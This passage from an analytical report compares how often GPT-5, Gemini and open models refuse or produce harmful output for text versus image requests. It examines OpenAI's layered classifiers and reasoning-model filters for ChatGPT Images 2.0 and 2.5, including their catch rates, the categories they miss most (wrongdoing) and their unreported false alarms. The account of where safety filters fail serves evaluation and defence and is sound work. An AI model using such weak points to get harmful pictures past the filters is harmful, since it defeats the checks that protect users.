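$$\frac{7 \times 26.4 - 100}{6} \approx 14\% \quad \text{for images and} \quad \frac{9 \times 6.2}{6} \approx 9\% \quad \text{for text.}$$

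GPT-5's gap would shrink to about 5 points. Under the same assumptions, Gemini's rates would be 35% for images and 55% for text, so its gap could easily result from the categories. UniSAFE therefore provides good evidence of a harm gap for GPT-5 but weak evidence for Gemini.

### Who declines the request

Lee and colleagues also recorded whether the model or the system around it stopped each request. They counted a refusal as the model's own if the first 20 characters of the reply contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

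In text tasks, GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals itself, while most of Gemini's came from the system around the model. In image tasks, every refusal by either product came from the surrounding system.

The severity scores give a rough idea of how many requests each product refused. The reasoning that gave a ceiling for the open models also gives a floor, because a harmful output scores at least 2. With $r$ as the share refused and $h$ as the share answered harmfully,

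$$1 + h - \text{ARR} \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 + 2h - \text{ARR}$$

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5's text replies have $h = 0.021$ and an ARR of 0.41, so $r$ is between 61% and 63%. A refusal scores 0 whichever judge is used, so the true value of $r$ should also lie within the range calculated from GPT-5 Nano's verdicts. The table gives the overlap between the two ranges. The last column divides the average ASR by the share of requests that the product did not refuse.

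| Output | Requests refused | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 61–63% | 16–17% |
| GPT-5, images | 51–71% | 54–91% |
| Gemini 2.5, text | 15–31% | 43–52% |
| Gemini 2.5, images | 15–50% | 52–88% |

These ranges are approximate because the published scores are rounded averages over categories, but they suggest that GPT-5 has a large harm gap and only a small refusal gap. OpenAI's service refused between about 50% and 70% of the image requests, which is close to its refusal rate for text.

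The difference comes from the requests that weren't refused. About five out of six of GPT-5's text replies to these requests were still harmless, but more than half of the pictures were harmful. In text, GPT-5 seems able to answer only part of a request or redirect it to something safe. A filter can only allow or block a picture, so anything it misses goes to an image generator that mostly draws what the user asked for.

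GPT-5 wrote most of its text refusals itself. If we count only refusals written by the model, it declined at least 30% of text requests and no image requests. The open models show the same large gap, but OpenAI's filters hide much of GPT-5's gap from users.

We can't conclude that GPT-5 would never decline to draw, because a request that a filter blocks before the model replies counts as a system-level refusal even if the model would have refused it too. But the model also wrote no refusals for the requests that the filters let through, and many of those produced harmful pictures. Most refusals of image requests therefore seem to happen outside the model.

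### One Gemini model in both modes

Peng and colleagues provide a better test of Gemini because they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for both text and pictures.

| Result | Text requests | Image requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 67.6% | 22.3% |
| Unsafe in light of the request | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Unsafe on its own | 1.0% | 26.9% |
| Safe on both checks | 99.0% | 66.9% |

Gemini's refusal gap is 45 points and its harm gap is 32 points. Among the open models in the same benchmark, Show-o2 has the largest harm gap, at 23.5 points. Gemini's is larger mainly because its text is so safe. Its images were unsafe 33% of the time, about as often as those from Janus-Pro and Show-o2, which refused nothing.

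If the refused requests all count as safe, about 43% of the pictures Gemini generated were unsafe. Among the open models, Tar-7B had the highest rate, at 42%. So refusals lowered Gemini's overall rate to roughly that of the open models, but the pictures it generated were no safer than theirs.

Peng and colleagues don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by Google's filters. The 22% probably consists mostly of filter blocks, because Lee and colleagues found only system-level refusals when the same model generated images. The text refusals are more likely to be the model's own, because the judge checks for an explicit statement that the model is declining.

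In UniSAFE, 36% of Gemini's text replies were harmful, compared with 1% in Uni-SafeBench. The benchmarks tested different Gemini models, but Uni-SafeBench's blunt text requests probably explain more of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write UniSAFE's requests, and it may be less likely to refuse wording it produced.

Part of the 45-point refusal gap probably arises because the text requests were easier to recognise as harmful than the image requests. A test with strictly matched requests might find a smaller gap, but the gap is unlikely to disappear altogether, since Gemini refused three times as many text requests as image requests.

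Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, but only its text output, because they couldn't access its image generation through the API. It refused 87% of harmful text requests, and 98% of its replies were safe. Uni-SafeBench therefore can't show whether GPT-4o has either gap.

### The layers around ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI's documents describe in more detail how a company protects image generation. ChatGPT originally generated images with DALL·E, a separate diffusion model. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, which it described as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT" (OpenAI, 2025). It warned that the new design brought new abilities and new risks, including risks from using one image to make another.

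The launch version already had safety classifiers for both text and images. By April 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) appeared, a request went through four steps:

1. Safety classifiers check the request and refuse it if it violates OpenAI's policies.
2. A safety reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to text and images, checks everything that goes into the image generator.
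3. The image generator draws the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the picture before the user sees it.

This report counts the first step, which OpenAI calls an "upstream refusal", as a system-level refusal because a classifier makes the decision. The blocks in steps 2 and 4 also count as system-level refusals. OpenAI reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse and may suspend the accounts involved.

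The description treats the image generator as a component that receives requests from the rest of the system, which leaves open whether the same weights generate ChatGPT's text and images. If they don't, GPT-5's harm gap may partly reflect a difference between two models, as Gemini's does in UniSAFE. This makes little difference to a user, because the product still fulfills image requests when it would refuse the equivalent text requests.

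### How much the filters catch

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts it had designed to produce pictures that violate its policies. The test measured how many violating pictures the generator made and how many of them each layer would have caught. A grader model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

Images 2.0 has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it draws.

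| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated policy before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Safe after filtering, out of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

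The thinking mode has more pictures because it produced so few violations in the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to better estimate how well the filters worked.

In instant mode, the filters cut the share of violating pictures from 22% to 0.9%. Someone with access to the generator but not the filters could therefore expect about 25 times as many violating pictures from the same prompts.

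Using two checks helps because they tend to miss different things. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share of violating pictures that both missed in instant mode would be

$$(1 - 0.873)(1 - 0.772) \approx 2.9\%$$

The actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.1%, and the actual figure was 12.5%. A violating picture that gets past the image check is therefore only slightly more likely than other violating pictures to come from a prompt that gets past the prompt check. This is a good reason to check both the prompt and the image, even though the image check catches more violations on its own.

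The 0.9% is not comparable with GPT-5's 26.4% in UniSAFE, and the gap does not show that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem. The prompts, graders, products and definitions of harm all differ. OpenAI counts violations of its own policies, while UniSAFE uses its own list of harms, which includes disturbing images, so OpenAI may allow some pictures that UniSAFE counts as harmful. OpenAI also wrote its own test, knowing the policies its filters enforce.

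### Reasoning before drawing

The drop from 22.0% to 6.7% between the two modes is especially relevant to the refusal gap. It happened before any filtering, so something about thinking mode made the pictures themselves safer.

OpenAI attributes the drop to a training method it calls safe completions, which taught the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. A request for a gory battle might, for instance, lead to a picture of soldiers without the gore. The method doesn't require the model to refuse, so it wouldn't add to a count of refusals.

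This fits the explanation that open models fail to refuse because image mode gives them no chance to apply what they learned in text. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before generating the image, and safety training can influence the result at that stage. The improvement is much larger than most that researchers have achieved by editing open models, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

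We can't tell from this result how much of the improvement comes from the safety training and how much from the reasoning itself. Thinking mode also uses tools and may write more detailed instructions for the generator. Testing the same mode without the safety training would separate these effects, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

The filters missed 12.5% of the violations that remained in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in instant mode. Most likely, the thinking model had already made the obvious cases safe, leaving subtler ones. As a result, both modes had almost the same share of unsafe pictures after filtering, at 0.9% and 0.8%, and thinking mode offered ChatGPT users little extra safety on this test. Thinking mode would matter more if a filter failed or someone found a way around it.

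### Changes in Images 2.5

OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, in two versions called Sunburst and Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the filters build on those for Images 2.0, but language models, rather than classifiers, now check requests in the first step. OpenAI also added a check that considers input pictures and instructions together. This should help with harmful edits in which the picture and the instruction each look innocent separately.

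OpenAI tested the new versions and Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Both new versions showed fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0, but the differences could be due to chance. Both also showed more safe pictures, and those increases are statistically significant. The new generators may be slightly better at producing a safe picture from an unsafe prompt, or the new filters may block less.

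These results aren't comparable with those from April. In instant mode, Images 2.0 let through 0.9% unsafe pictures on the April test and 1.64% on this one. Sunburst's 1.09% suggests a slight improvement over Images 2.0 on the same prompts, whereas comparing it with the April figure would suggest that safety had become worse.

The table gives Sunburst's results by type of request, which show where the system depends most on blocking. The last column is the share of requests that were blocked, divided by the share that were either blocked or led to an unsafe picture.

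| Type of request | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe results blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
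| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

Only about one in ten sexual prompts led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked almost all the others, even though OpenAI says it also filters training data to reduce explicit material. We can't tell how many of the blocked prompts the generator would have illustrated, because the filters may have stopped some before it started. Lee and colleagues found GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 relatively robust on sexual content, and filters like these are a plausible reason.

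The filters did worst on wrongdoing, where they missed more than one in five unsafe results. A picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary, which makes it harder to spot than nudity. FVH-Bench found the same weakness in detectors built for image safety.

The numbers behind this comparison are small. Sunburst's results for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 unsafe pictures from 245 prompts, Flare's with 8, and Images 2.0's with 6. Failures on wrongdoing are therefore not clearly increasing, but they are common enough to suggest that wrongdoing is harder to filter than sexual content, where Sunburst apparently let through only one picture.

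OpenAI released a newer model, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, as PCQuest reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

### Pictures that contain text

As image generators improve, the difference between text and pictures becomes less clear. Images 2.0 can produce dense, legible text, so a user could ask for dangerous instructions as an infographic instead of a written answer.

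In testing, OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, including a version of its biological safety policy written for images. It tested the filter on 772 such pictures and says the filter performed about as well as the equivalent filters for text.

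For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the biology and cybersecurity tests it uses for language models. It told the generator to draw its reasoning and final answer, then graded only the answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. In April, it had dismissed the cybersecurity risk without such a test, reasoning that an image model can't run code.

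Researchers could use the same approach to measure the refusal gap. Most benchmarks have to use different requests for text and images, because few harmful texts have an exact visual equivalent. A written answer and a picture of that answer contain the same information. If a system refused to write the answer but drew it, neither the wording of the request nor the type of harm could explain the difference.

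### Harmless requests that filters block

A filter can always catch more harmful pictures by blocking more requests, so its catch rate means little without its rate of false alarms. The system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't report how often the filters block harmless requests in general, and all the prompts in the main tests were adversarial. OpenAI says its biological filter has similar precision to its text filters, but gives no figure.

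Even a low rate of false alarms could affect many people. Suppose that one in 1,000 image requests is harmful and that a filter catches 96% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 960 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The 96% is OpenAI's figure for Images 2.0 in instant mode, and the other inputs are invented.

The independent benchmarks have the same limitation. Peng and colleagues exclude false alarms from their study, and UniSAFE contains only harmful scenarios, so a service that refused every image request would score perfectly on both. We can't tell whether GPT-5 produces fewer harmful pictures than Gemini because its filters are more accurate or because they are stricter. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused far more often than Gemini in every task, so strictness probably accounts for at least part of the difference.
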